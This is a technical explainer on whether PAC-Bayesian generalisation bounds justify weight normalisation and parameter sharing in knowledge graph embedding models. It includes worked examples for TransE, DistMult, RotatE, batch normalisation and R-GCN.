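# Weight normalisation and parameter sharing in knowledge graph models: what generalisation theory justifies and where it fails

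## Knowledge graphs, the generalisation gap and what a bound says

A knowledge graph is a set of facts, each written as a triple of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Washington_DC, Capital_Of, USA). Even the largest, such as Wikidata and DBpedia, are incomplete, so researchers train models to predict the missing facts. These models store what they learn in vectors and matrices, and their designers commonly limit the norms of these vectors and matrices and share some parameters across relations. Learning theory offers a justification for both practices. The generalisation gap is a model's loss on all the facts minus its loss on the training facts, and a generalisation bound is a proved upper limit on that gap. Limiting the norms or sharing parameters lowers the bound, so the model should do better on facts it never saw. Lee, Hwang and Whang (2024) proved such a bound for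 a broad family of models in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Knowledge Graph Representation Learning*. They wrote that it "can provide theoretical justification" for normalising weights and entity vectors, and that it can explain why parameter sharing works.

A generalisation bound justifies a tactic such as weight normalisation or parameter sharing only if three conditions hold. First, the tactic has to lower the bound by enough to matter. Second, the lower bound has to come with a smaller generalisation gap, which is not guaranteed because the gap can grow while the bound above it falls. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Transductive Generalization for GNNs via Optimal Transport*, found that one bound of this type often ranked graph networks in the wrong order. Third, the smaller gap has to come with better predictions, but a model can also close the gap by doing badly on its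 training facts.

### Entities, relations and scores

A small graph, slightly enlarged from an example of Lee and colleagues, has four entities (Washington_DC, USA, Vienna, Austria) and two relations (Capital_Of, Contains). It records three facts: (Washington_DC, Capital_Of, USA), (Vienna, Capital_Of, Austria) and (Austria, Contains, Vienna). Four entities and two relations allow 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 triples, so 29 are missing. Among the missing triples, (USA, Contains, Washington_DC) is true and (Vienna, Capital_Of, USA) is false. Link prediction is the task of telling true missing triples from false ones.

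Researchers test knowledge graph models in two ways. *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, 2013) uses ranking. It replaces the head of each test triple with every entity in turn, sorts the results by score and records the rank of the correct entity, then does the same for the tail. A common summary is hits@10, the share of cases in which the correct entity ranks in the top ten. Lee and colleagues instead use classification. Their model scores each triple once for the label "true" and once for "false", and predicts the label with the higher score. The bound concerns classification, while many published accuracy figures come from ranking, so results on one task are only weak evidence about the other.

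To score a triple, a model first needs an embedding for each entity and relation, meaning a vector of learned numbers. A decoder turns the vectors of a triple into a score. Suppose that three entities have these embeddings, each of length one:

- Washington_DC: (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- USA: (0.6, 0, 0.8)
- Vienna: (0, 0.6, 0.8)

TransE, the model of Bordes and colleagues, treats a relation as a movement through space. Head plus relation should land near the tail, and the distance that remains measures how implausible the triple is. Let Capital_Of be (0.1, −0.8, 0.7). Washington_DC plus Capital_Of gives (0.7, 0, 0.7), which misses USA by 0.1 in the first place and 0.1 in the third, a total distance of 0.2. Vienna plus Capital_Of gives (0.1, −0.2, 1.5), which misses USA by 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.4. The true triple wins easily. (Adding up the absolute differences is one of the two distances that Bordes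 and colleagues tried; the other is ordinary straight-line distance.)

DistMult, which Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, multiplies vectors where TransE adds them. It multiplies the head, relation and tail place by place, then sums the results to get a score. A higher score means a more plausible triple. With Capital_Of now set to the weights (2, 1, −1), Washington_DC and USA score 0.6 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.72, because the other two places contain a zero. Vienna and USA score 0.8 × (−1) × 0.8 = −0.64. Swapping head and tail doesn't change the product, so (USA, Capital_Of, Washington_DC) also scores 0.72. Liu, Wu and Yang (2017) point out in *Analogical Inference for Multi-Relational Embeddings* that DistMult can therefore represent only symmetric relations. In return, it needs far fewer parameters than a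 general bilinear model, which has a full matrix for each relation. DistMult keeps only the diagonal, so at the vector length of 100 that Yang and colleagues used, it has 100 numbers per relation instead of 10,000.

In both models as first published, an entity's embedding is a row of numbers that training adjusts. *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Schlichtkrull, van den Berg and colleagues, 2017) puts an encoder before the decoder to compute entity vectors from the graph. This encoder, R-GCN, is a network that updates each entity's vector in layers. Each layer multiplies every neighbour's vector by a matrix that belongs to the connecting relation, then adds up the results (sum aggregation) or averages them (mean aggregation). It then adds the entity's own vector, multiplied by a further matrix, and applies a simple non-linear function. With two layers, information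 travels two steps through the graph. The encoder is meant to use hints from an entity's neighbourhood. For example, if Mikhail Baryshnikov was educated at the Vaganova Academy, he probably lived in Russia.

In each layer, R-GCN uses a separate matrix for each direction of each relation. FB15k-237, a standard test set drawn from the knowledge graph Freebase, has 237 relations, so a two-layer encoder needs 948 relation matrices, many of them for relations with few facts to learn from. This is the practical reason for sharing parameters, for instance by basis decomposition, which builds every relation's matrix as a weighted sum of a few common ones.

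### Loss, margin and gap

The bound compares a full set of labelled triples, both true and false, with a training set drawn at random from it. For one of their experiments, Lee and colleagues cut a small graph out of FB15k-237, with 1,496 entities and 179 relations. Its full set has 52,318 triples, of which 41,873, about 80%, form the training set. The source lists only true facts, so the researchers made false triples by replacing the head or tail of true ones. Those entities and relations allow about 400 million triples, and the full set holds roughly one in 7,700 of them. A small generalisation gap on the full set therefore does not guarantee good ranking against every possible wrong answer.

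The classification loss is the share of triples for which the right label does not score higher than the wrong one. The margin loss also counts triples for which the right label leads by no more than a margin, gamma. Suppose that on four triples the right label leads by 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.4. The classification loss is 1/4. With gamma at 0.5, the third triple also counts as an error, so the margin loss is 2/4.

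Both losses count errors, and a count has no useful gradient for training, so models train on a smoother loss. TransE adds gamma to the distance of a true triple and subtracts the distance of a corrupted one. If the result is positive, it is the penalty; otherwise the penalty is zero. With the distances above and gamma at 1, the result is 1 + 0.2 − 1.4 = −0.2, so there is no penalty. With gamma at 2, the penalty is 0.8.

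A margin means little unless the scale of the scores is known. Doubling every entity vector in DistMult multiplies every score by four, so the margins also grow fourfold even though the ranking is unchanged. Norms and margins therefore appear together in generalisation theory.

In the bound, the gap is the classification loss on the full set minus the margin loss on the training set. Because the full set includes the training triples, this gap is smaller than the difference between held-out and training loss that practitioners usually look at. If 80% of the triples are in training and both losses use the same margin, the gap is one fifth of that difference. A model that memorised its training triples and guessed the rest with 50% accuracy would then have a gap of 0.1, and one that got all the rest wrong would have a gap of 0.2. A stricter margin on the training loss can only lower these figures.

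A generalisation bound is a proved statement that, with a stated probability (such as 95%) over the random draw of the training set, the gap does not exceed a certain number. Theorists call a bound vacuous when that number is too large to exclude anything, such as an error rate of at most 5. The standard should be tougher when the gap is measured on a full set that includes the training triples. If 80% of the triples are used for training, arithmetic alone limits the gap to 0.2, so a bound of 0.5 adds nothing, even though it looks informative.

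### A smaller gap with worse predictions

Imagine two models, A and B, and 1,000 labelled triples, of which 800 are for training. To keep the example simple, gamma is zero.

| | Errors in training (of 800) | Errors held out (of 200) | Errors in full set | Gap | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 240 (30%) | 64 (32%) | 304 (30.4%) | 0.4 points | 68% |
| Model B | 8 (1%) | 40 (20%) | 48 (4.8%) | 3.8 points | 80% |

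Model B is the better choice for anyone who wants correct facts, even though model A's gap is only about a tenth of B's. The loss on the full set is the training loss plus the gap, and B's low training loss easily makes up for its larger gap. A norm constraint or a sharing scheme can turn a model like B into one like A if it leaves the model too weak to fit its training data.

A model whose learned weights are all zero has the smallest possible norms. It gives both labels the same score for every triple. Because the definition of Lee and colleagues counts ties as errors, the model misclassifies every triple, both in training and outside it, so its generalisation gap is exactly zero.

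Real models also differ in how well they fit the training data. TransE beat Structured Embeddings, an older and more expressive model, on test facts, and Bordes and colleagues attributed much of the difference to underfitting in the older model. On 50,000 of the training triples, TransE ranked the right entity in its top ten 42.7% of the time, compared with 35.5% for Structured Embeddings. Because TransE had fewer parameters and also fitted the training data better, its success does not show that fewer parameters help by narrowing the generalisation gap.

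### Two norms of a matrix

A norm constraint is any procedure that fixes, caps or penalises the size of weights or embeddings. For a vector, size usually means length. A matrix has several measures of size, two of which matter here. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) will serve as an example.

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, regardless of their positions in the matrix. Here it is √(9 + 0 + 16 + 25) = √50, or about 7.07.

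The spectral norm of the matrix is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The matrix maps (1, 1) to (3, 9), increasing the length from 1.41 to 9.49, a factor of 6.71. It stretches no other direction more, so its spectral norm is 6.71. It stretches the direction (1, −1) least, by a factor of 2.24. The squares of these two factors, 45 and 5, add up to 50, the square of the Frobenius norm.

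The spectral norm therefore never exceeds the Frobenius norm, and in large matrices it can be far smaller. For example, the 100-by-100 identity matrix leaves every vector unchanged, so its spectral norm is 1, but its Frobenius norm is 10. A bound that multiplies norms over several layers can therefore vary greatly depending on which norm it uses. The bound of Lee and colleagues grows with the largest Frobenius norm among the learned matrices (s), the number of encoder layers (L) and the number of learned matrices (N_w).

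### What PAC-Bayes does

If a model is fixed before anyone looks at the data, its loss on a random sample of triples is a fair estimate of its loss on all of them. After training on that sample, the loss is no longer a fair estimate, because training searches a huge number of possible weights for some that do well on those particular triples. The classical remedy is the union bound, which gives a looser guarantee as the number of candidates grows. Real-valued weights have infinitely many candidates, so the union bound can't be applied to them directly. Alquier's *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) presents PAC-Bayes as a generalisation of the union bound that applies to any set of parameters, finite or continuous.

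PAC-Bayes replaces the count with a comparison between two probability distributions over the weights. The analyst fixes the prior without using the training data, while the posterior depends on the result of training. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) summarises the principle as a penalty on posteriors that deviate from the prior, usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The link to Bayesian statistics is weak, despite the names. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) explains that the prior is an analytical device that the learning algorithm may never use, and that the posterior need not come from Bayes' rule.

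A trained knowledge graph model has a single set of weights, so Lee and colleagues create a posterior by adding random noise to them. The noise must be small enough that, with probability above one half, every score moves by less than a quarter of the margin. Their prior is a bell curve centred on zero, so weights with small norms give a small divergence. At the sizes of the Freebase sample and a probability of 95%, their general theorem limits the gap to about 0.02 when the divergence is 100. The limit rises to 0.22 at a divergence of 10,000, already above the arithmetical ceiling of 0.2, and to 2.2 at a million.

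The bound depends on the position of the posterior relative to the prior. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that applying the same invertible transformation to both leaves the bound unchanged. Small norms therefore give a tighter bound because the prior is centred at zero. If the prior were centred on the random initial weights, the bound would be tighter for weights that stayed near those values, whatever their size.

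### Why the setting is transductive

Most learning theory assumes that training examples are drawn independently from an unknown source that never runs out. A knowledge graph with a fixed list of entities and relations has only a finite number of possible triples. Tolstikhin, Blanchard and Kloft (2014) describe a framework that fits this case, transductive learning, in which training examples are drawn without replacement from a finite population and the learner also has the test examples without their labels. In Lee and colleagues' version, every entity and relation appears in training, and only some combinations are new. For example, the model already has vectors for USA, Contains and Washington_DC when it is tested on (USA, Contains, Washington_DC). The guarantee does not cover entities added to the graph later, such as Canberra.

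Drawing training triples without replacement tightens the bound. The theorem of Lee and colleagues extends a result from Bégin, Germain and colleagues (2014), *PAC-Bayesian Theory for Transductive Learning*. Its bound includes the square root of the share of triples left out of training, which is about 0.45 when a fifth are left out. As the training set approaches the full set, this factor shrinks towards zero, as expected, because fewer triples remain unseen.

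The transductive framework also helps with dependence between examples, which arises because an encoder computes each entity's vector from its neighbours. Park and colleagues make this argument for node classification, where the task is to label the entities of a graph. They argue that the transductive guarantee concerns one fixed data set, so dependence within that set does not invalidate it. Some proofs need an extra condition. For example, the transductive bounds in *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* (2025) require a stable algorithm, one whose predictions barely change when a training example and a test example are swapped.

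When a link prediction model has an encoder, the training triples are also the edges that the encoder works on, so the same weights give a different scoring function for each draw of the training set. This differs from node classification, where the graph stays the same whichever labels the learner sees. The theorem assumes that the weights alone determine the scoring function, which is true of TransE and DistMult without an encoder. With an encoder, the model's access to its own training edges could lower the training loss in a way that the divergence term does not obviously cover.

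The guarantee also requires the draw to be random. Benchmarks meet this condition because of how they are built. Bordes and colleagues built FB15k, the parent of FB15k-237, from entities and relations with at least 100 mentions in Freebase, and split its 592,213 triples at random. The facts missing from a working knowledge graph are probably spread much less evenly, with more of them about obscure entities that have few recorded facts.

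## Ways to limit the size of weights and embeddings

The case for normalisation in Lee and colleagues' bound depends on s, the largest Frobenius norm among the learned matrices. But researchers use "normalisation" and "regularisation" for at least five procedures, only two of which guarantee an upper limit on s.

In the rules below, W is a matrix and w, e and v are vectors. ‖w‖ is the length of w, ‖W‖_F is the Frobenius norm of W, and σ(W) is the spectral norm of W. The designer chooses the constants c and λ.

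| Procedure | Rule | Does it cap s? |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling after each update | replace W by c × W / ‖W‖_F | Yes, at exactly c |
| Unit-length entity embeddings | replace e by e / ‖e‖ | No, because relation parameters stay free |
| Norm penalty | add λ × (sum of squared or cubed entries) to the loss | No, but it pulls norms down |
| Spectral normalisation | use W / σ(W) in place of W | Yes, but loosely |
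| Length-direction reparametrisation | write w as g × v / ‖v‖ and train g and v | No |

The two "yes" entries assume that the designer applies the rule to every learned matrix.

### Rescaling to a fixed Frobenius norm

Suppose c is 10 and a weight matrix has rows (4, 2) and (4, 8), which give it a Frobenius norm of 10. A gradient step changes the rows to (3, 0) and (4, 5), lowering the norm to 7.07. Multiplying every entry by 10/7.07 gives (4.24, 0) and (5.66, 7.07) and restores the norm to 10. The procedure keeps the norm fixed at c, even when this means enlarging the matrix, whereas a strict cap would change only matrices whose norm exceeded c.

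Lee and colleagues rescaled every weight matrix in this way after each update, with c set to 10, 15 or 20. They did this because, in the proof of the bound, every matrix has norm s, and they wanted to vary s while keeping the aggregation and the number of layers constant.

### Entity embeddings of length one

During training, TransE limits the length of entity vectors only. At the start of each iteration, the algorithm of Bordes and colleagues divides every entity vector by its length, then draws a small batch of triples and takes a gradient step. If a step moves Washington_DC from (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (0.6, 0.9, 0.2), its length becomes 1.1, and the next iteration first shrinks it to (0.55, 0.82, 0.18). The algorithm normalises relation vectors once, before training, and does not limit their length after that.

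A reviewer for the NIPS conference asked how important this constraint was. The published paper calls it important because without it training could trivially lower the loss by "artificially increasing entity embeddings norms". In the earlier margin-loss example, the distances were 0.2 and 1.4, gamma was 2 and the penalty was 0.8. If every entity and relation vector doubles, the distances become 0.4 and 2.8. Since 2 + 0.4 − 2.8 is negative, the penalty falls to zero, even though the model has learned nothing and ranks the two triples as before.

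Bordes and colleagues closed this loophole for entities and left relation vectors free, which was enough because of the triangle inequality. When a corrupted triple replaces the head h with another entity h′, its distance differs from that of the true triple by at most the distance between h and h′, however long the relation vector is. Entity vectors have length one, so with Euclidean distance this difference is at most 2. If the distance adds up absolute differences, the limit is larger but still fixed. Squaring the distance would reopen the loophole, because the difference between two squared distances contains a term that grows in proportion to the length of the relation vector. Bordes and colleagues trained with unsquared distances and used the squared form only to compare TransE with another model.

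The rule therefore had nothing to do with the generalisation gap, and its effect on s is unusual. In the notation of Lee and colleagues, the entity vectors are the rows of one large matrix. If each row has length one, the matrix's Frobenius norm is the square root of the number of entities. For the 14,541 entities of FB15k-237, the norm is constant at 120.6, far above the 10 to 20 in the rescaling experiments. The relation vectors form a second matrix, whose norm has no limit but probably stays smaller in practice. A relation vector that leads exactly from one unit vector to another has a length of at most 2, while the 237 relation vectors would need a typical length of about 7.8 for their matrix to have a larger norm than the entity matrix.

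The freedom of the relation vectors matters much more in PairRE. This model gives each relation two vectors, multiplies the head by one and the tail by the other, element by element, and measures the distance between the two products. *PairRE* (Chao, He and colleagues, 2020) held entity embeddings at length one "to remove scaling freedoms" but deliberately left the relation vectors unconstrained, because their size helps the model handle relations with many correct answers.

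They illustrate this in one dimension, without the constraint on entities. A tail counts as plausible if its product lies within gamma of the head's product, so the plausible tails fill an interval of width 2 × gamma divided by the absolute value of the relation's tail number. With gamma at 1, the interval has width 2 for a tail number of 1 and width 20 for a tail number of 0.1. Shrinking the tail number therefore lets a relation such as DirectorOf include all of Steven Spielberg's films.

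In Lee and colleagues' framework, PairRE's learned matrices are the entity matrix with each column multiplied by an entry of a relation vector. Doubling the relation vector doubles the Frobenius norm of its matrix, so s has no upper limit for PairRE, even though every entity vector has length one.

### Penalties in the loss

The L2 penalty adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the loss. With plain gradient descent, this multiplies every weight by a factor slightly below one at each update, which is why the method is also known as weight decay. *Adaptive L2 Regularization in Person Re-Identification* (2020) reports that Loshchilov and colleagues showed that the L2 penalty and weight decay are not equivalent under optimisers such as Adam, which adapt the step size to the gradients.

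Suppose the weights are (3, 4), which have length 5, and the learning rate and λ are both 0.1. If the gradient of the data loss is (1, −2), the data loss alone would move the weights to (2.9, 4.2). The penalty also subtracts 2% of the old weights, which gives (2.84, 4.12). The weights still grow, but to a length of 5.004 rather than the 5.10 they would have reached without the penalty.

A penalty thus sets no cap on the weights during training, but it does limit them at the optimum. Weights of zero incur no penalty, so the best weights cannot have a higher total of data loss and penalty than the data loss at zero. Their squared norm is therefore at most that loss divided by λ. In a two-label problem with the usual logarithmic loss, a model with zero weights has an average loss of 0.69, so with λ at 0.01 the norm of the best weights is at most the square root of 69, or about 8.3. This limit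 applies only to models that training has brought below the zero-weight total, and it loosens as λ gets smaller.

For knowledge graph models that multiply vectors or matrices, such as DistMult, the popular choice is to penalise the squared Frobenius norms of the entity and relation parameters. Lacroix, Usunier and Obozinski (2018), in *Canonical Tensor Decomposition for Knowledge Base Completion*, proposed cubes instead of squares. For each training triple, their N3 penalty is

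(λ/3) × (sum of |x|³ over all entries x of the head, relation and tail vectors).

With the DistMult vectors used earlier, the head (0.6, 0.8, 0) contributes 0.728, the relation (2, 1, −1) contributes 10 and the tail (0.6, 0, 0.8) contributes 0.728. The penalty is a third of the sum times λ, or 3.82λ. If the learning rate and λ are again 0.1, this term alone moves the relation vector to (1.96, 0.99, −0.99), whereas the squared penalty would move it to (1.96, 0.98, −0.98). N3 shrinks small entries less than the squared penalty does. An entry of 0.1 would shrink by 0.1% under N3 and by 2% under the squared penalty.

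The penalty uses a cube because of how these models compute scores. CP, the main model that Lacroix and colleagues studied, multiplies three vectors position by position and adds up the results, as DistMult does, but gives each entity one vector as a head and another as a tail. Each position therefore has three columns of numbers, one each for heads, relations and tails. Doubling one column and halving another leaves every score unchanged, so the columns' lengths affect the scores only through their product, which can be called the strength of the position. For a given strength, the penalty is lowest when the three columns are equally long.

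A place of strength 8 then has three columns of length 2, and their average squared length is 4. Two places of strength 4 have a penalty of 2.52 each, for a total of 5.04. The squared penalty is therefore lower for a few strong places than for several weaker ones with the same total strength, and Lacroix and colleagues proved that it does not correspond to any norm of the full table of scores. With cubed lengths, the penalty is simply the total strength, which is 8 in both cases. The trace norm, a standard penalty for two-way tables, behaves the same way. Lacroix and colleagues also measured length in a way that makes its cube a plain sum over entries, so an update needs to change only the entries of the current triple.

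N3 was thus designed as a principled penalty for three-way tables, and it is not an especially good tool for lowering s. For example, a matrix with ten entries of 1 and a matrix with 10,000 entries of 0.1 have the same sum of cubes, but their Frobenius norms are 3.2 and 10. N3 also applies to fewer models than the squared penalty. As *Duality-Induced Regularizer for Tensor Factorization Based Knowledge Graph Completion* (2020) points out, it does not apply to RESCAL, which uses a full matrix for each relation.

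### Dividing by the spectral norm

Spectral normalisation divides a matrix W by its spectral norm σ(W), so that it can no longer lengthen any vector. If a gradient step produces the rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the spectral norm is 6.71 and the network uses (0.45, 0) and (0.60, 0.75) instead. Computing the norm exactly at each step would be slow, so *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) estimates it by power iteration, which multiplies a vector repeatedly by the matrix and its transpose. Starting from (1, 0), the first estimate for this matrix is 5 and the second is 6.67.

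Miyato and colleagues wanted to stabilise the training of generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. If the discriminator separates the two perfectly, its output no longer changes with small changes to the image, and the generator gets no signal to learn from. Miyato and colleagues therefore limit the spectral norm of every layer in the discriminator, which limits how sharply its output can change. They contrast this method with an earlier one by Yoshida and Miyato, which adds the spectral norm to the loss as a penalty and so never sets it to a chosen value.

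After the division, no singular value exceeds 1. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared singular values, so the Frobenius norm is at most the square root of the matrix's smaller dimension. The Frobenius norm is 1.05 in the small example, but it can be as high as 10 for a 100-by-100 matrix, as it is for the identity matrix. Spectral normalisation therefore caps s, but the cap rises with the width of the network. Lee and colleagues give *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification* (Oono and Suzuki, 2019) as one example of weight normalisation that their bound can justify, but its experiments vary the largest singular value, so they limit the Frobenius norm only loosely.

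Miyato and colleagues also argued against limiting the Frobenius norm directly. If a 2-by-2 matrix must have a Frobenius norm of 1, it can preserve the length of vectors in one direction and erase the other, or it can keep both directions and shrink each to 0.71. When a layer has to pass on a strong signal, the limit therefore favours dropping directions, and with them features of the input. A spectral limit avoids this trade-off because all the singular values can be 1 at once. The argument concerns discriminators, but the same arithmetic applies to the rescaled matrices of a knowledge graph encoder.

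### The method named "weight normalization"

Salimans and Kingma (2016), in *Weight Normalization*, split each weight vector w into a length g and a direction v / ‖v‖, and train g and v instead of w. They write that this has the effect of "fixing" the norm of w, which can mislead because the norm equals g whatever v is, but g is learned and has no upper limit.

Let v be (3, 4) and g be 2, so that w is (1.2, 1.6). Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to w is (−1, −2). The gradient for g is the part of this that lies along v:

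(−1 × 3 − 2 × 4) / 5 = −2.2.

The remainder, multiplied by g / ‖v‖, is the gradient for v, (0.128, −0.096), which is at right angles to v. With a learning rate of 0.5, g rises to 3.1 and v moves to (2.94, 4.05). The new weight vector is (1.82, 2.51), of length 3.1. Ordinary gradient descent would have moved the weight vector from (1.2, 1.6) to (1.7, 2.6), of length 3.11. The reparametrisation slightly changed the direction of the step but barely limited the length of the weight vector.

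Weight normalisation does not cap s, because the Frobenius norm of a matrix built from such rows is the square root of the sum of their squared g values, and each g can grow as large as minimising the loss requires. Salimans and Kingma also tried training the logarithm of g so that it could more easily span a wide range of magnitudes, but found no advantage.

They wanted to speed up training. Separating length from direction improves the conditioning of the problem, meaning that the steepness of the loss surface varies less between directions, so gradient descent converges sooner. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, their network learned faster with the method, but its final test error was 8.46%, against 8.43% with ordinary weights. They distinguish their method from earlier work that normalised the weights after each gradient step, which is closer to what Lee and colleagues did.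 A bound that depends on s could justify that earlier practice, but it doesn't support their method, which made the name "weight normalisation" popular.

### RotatE fixes size for another purpose

*RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses complex numbers, which can be pictured as points in a plane. It requires every entry of a relation vector to have modulus 1, that is, to lie at distance 1 from the origin. Multiplying an entity's entry by such a number rotates it without changing its modulus. For example, a quarter turn takes 3 + 4i to −4 + 3i, and both have modulus 5. For the relation entries, training changes only the angles.

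RotatE's restriction of relations to rotations counts as a norm constraint because it fixes the size of every relation embedding. But Sun and colleagues introduced it to represent patterns among relations. Two opposite rotations can represent a relation and its inverse, and two successive rotations can represent a composed relation such as "mother's husband". The constraint also does not cap s. Rotations leave the Frobenius norm of the entity matrix unchanged, so s equals that norm, which RotatE does not limit. TransE instead fixes the norms of entity embeddings and leaves those of relation embeddings unconstrained.

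Sun and colleagues used no regularisation because they found that a fixed margin, gamma, could prevent overfitting. The margin may help because their loss, unlike that of TransE, compares each distance with gamma separately, so that true triples should lie closer than gamma and corrupted ones farther away. With gamma at 1, a true triple at distance 0.2 and a corrupted one at 1.4 give a loss of 0.88. Doubling both distances lowers the loss to 0.59, but multiplying them by ten raises it to 1.31, because the true triple is now too far away. Scaling up the embeddings therefore lowers the loss only up to a point, unless the true triples have a distance of zero.

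They also built a variant that fixes the modulus of every entity entry at a constant C. This caps s, but at a large value. With C = 1, 1,000 entries per entity and the 14,541 entities of FB15k-237, the entity matrix has a Frobenius norm of about 3,800.

### Layers followed by batch normalisation

Batch normalisation takes the outputs of a unit over a batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It then applies a learned scale and shift. For example, a unit with a single weight of 2 and inputs 1, 2 and 3 has outputs 2, 4 and 6, which normalise to −1.22, 0 and 1.22. With a weight of 0.2, the outputs are 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, which normalise to the same values.

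The size of the weights therefore does not affect the function the network computes. In *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, van Laarhoven (2017) concluded that an L2 penalty on such weights makes them smaller but has no regularising effect. The same holds for v in Salimans and Kingma's method, because its length cancels out, but a penalty on g would still have an effect.

The penalty does change how fast the network learns. Under plain gradient descent, the effective learning rate is the nominal rate divided by the squared length of the weights, so halving that length quadruples the effective rate. Without a penalty, the weights tend to grow and learning slows. In van Laarhoven's experiments with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, test error stayed roughly constant as long as the effective learning rate did, even when the penalty varied. When he rescaled the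 weights to length one after every update, the strength of the penalty had almost no effect, except at very high values.

The theorem of Lee and colleagues does not cover networks with batch normalisation, because their encoder has none. In such networks, weight decay can make s arbitrarily small without changing any prediction or the generalisation gap.

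## Ways to share parameters across relations

Norm constraints limit the size of a model's learned numbers, while parameter sharing limits how many of them belong to a single relation. The need for sharing is easiest to see in R-GCN, the encoder of Schlichtkrull and colleagues. One layer computes the new vector of entity i as

new h_i = σ( Σ_r Σ_j (1/c) × W_r h_j + W_0 h_i ).

Here h_j is the current vector of a neighbour j that relation r connects to i, W_r is the matrix for that relation and direction, and W_0 is the matrix for the entity's own vector. In the link prediction experiments, c was the entity's total number of neighbours. The non-linear function σ can be ReLU, which replaces negative entries with zero.

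*Relational Graph Convolutional Networks* (Thanapalasingam, van Berkel and colleagues, 2021) reimplements R-GCN and explains why the direction of a relation matters. The triple (Amsterdam, located_in, The_Netherlands) should affect the vectors of both entities, but containing a city means something different from lying in a country. R-GCN therefore adds a reversed copy of every relation, so a graph with R relations needs 2R + 1 matrices per layer, including W_0.

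For FB15k-237, Schlichtkrull and colleagues used vectors of length 500, so a full matrix has 250,000 entries. With a full matrix for each of the 237 relations in each direction, one layer would need 474 × 250,000 = 118.5 million parameters, plus 250,000 for W_0. The training set has 272,115 triples, so each layer would have half a million parameters per relation to fit from an average of about 1,150 triples.

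This count assumes that entities enter the layer as vectors of length 500. Without such vectors, a common input is a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the entity's own position and 0 everywhere else. Each of the first layer's matrices then needs 14,541 × 500 entries, and together they have 3.4 billion. Thanapalasingam and colleagues point out that this amounts to learning a separate embedding of every entity for every relation.

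Schlichtkrull and colleagues argued for reducing the number of parameters because the model easily overfits rare relations and becomes very large. Later researchers also wanted models to transfer to new relations, since a matrix trained for Capital_Of is of no use on a graph of proteins.

### Smaller matrices that share nothing

Block-diagonal decomposition makes each relation's matrix smaller without sharing any of it. It sets W_r to zero everywhere except in B blocks along the diagonal:

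W_r = diag(Q_1r, Q_2r, …, Q_Br).

For FB15k-237, Schlichtkrull and colleagues used blocks of 5 by 5. With vectors of length 500, each relation's matrix has 100 blocks, and so 2,500 free entries instead of 250,000. The first five entries of a message then depend only on the first five entries of the neighbour's vector, the next five on the next five, and so on. This assumes that entries interact mostly within their own group. W_0 remains a full matrix, so the groups can still mix through the entity's own vector.

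In block decomposition, each block belongs to one relation, so a gradient through the matrix of Capital_Of changes only that relation's blocks. Schlichtkrull and colleagues therefore call block decomposition "a sparsity constraint on the weight matrices" and use "a form of effective weight sharing" only for basis decomposition. Lee and colleagues say both methods lower their generalisation bound. But R-GCN's published result on FB15k-237 used block decomposition, so it is evidence about small matrices rather than sharing.

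The smallest possible blocks are single numbers, which make W_r a diagonal matrix with 500 free entries. Thanapalasingam and colleagues used such matrices in a model that classifies entities. For link prediction, they instead compressed entity vectors from length 128 to 16 before any messages pass. This reduces each relation's matrix from 16,384 entries to 256 but, like the diagonal matrices, shares no parameters across relations.

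### A vector for each relation

The sharing schemes differ in how many learned numbers still belong to a single relation. CompGCN, which Vashishth, Sanyal and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Composition-Based Multi-Relational Graph Convolutional Networks*, leaves each relation a vector z_r for each direction. It first combines this vector with the neighbour's vector and then multiplies the result by a matrix that depends only on the direction of the edge:

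new h_i = σ( Σ W_dir φ(h_j, z_r) ).

There are three direction matrices: one for edges as recorded, one for reversed edges and one for the entity's own vector. A fourth matrix, W_rel, transforms the relation vectors for the next layer, so later layers need no new relation vectors. The decoder also uses the transformed vectors, whereas R-GCN's decoder has to learn its own.

The operation φ affects how freely a relation's vector can transform a neighbour's vector. If φ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, a neighbour vector (2, 1) and a relation vector (3, −1) give (6, −1). The relation can strengthen or suppress individual entries before the shared matrix mixes them. This is equivalent to giving each relation its own diagonal matrix, followed by a full matrix that all relations share.

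If φ subtracts, the message is W_dir h_j − W_dir z_r. All relations with the same direction then multiply the neighbour's vector by the same matrix, and each relation only shifts the message by a fixed vector. Vashishth and colleagues also tried circular correlation, in which each entry of the result is a sum of products between entries at different positions. Subtraction, multiplication and circular correlation all use the same number of parameters, but a relation has far less influence over its messages with subtraction than with multiplication.

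For FB15k-237, with vectors of length 500, CompGCN needs 475 relation vectors, including one for each entity's link to itself. These vectors contain 237,500 parameters for the whole encoder, and the four shared matrices add a million per layer.

### A few matrices for all relations

With B common matrices, the formula for basis decomposition is

W_r = a_r1 V_1 + a_r2 V_2 + … + a_rB V_B.

Only the coefficients a_r1 to a_rB are specific to relation r. Schlichtkrull and colleagues used two bases for link prediction on FB15k and on WN18 (a graph of relations between words), and up to 40 for classifying entities. With two bases and vectors of length 500, a layer has 500,000 parameters in the bases and 2 × 474 = 948 coefficients.

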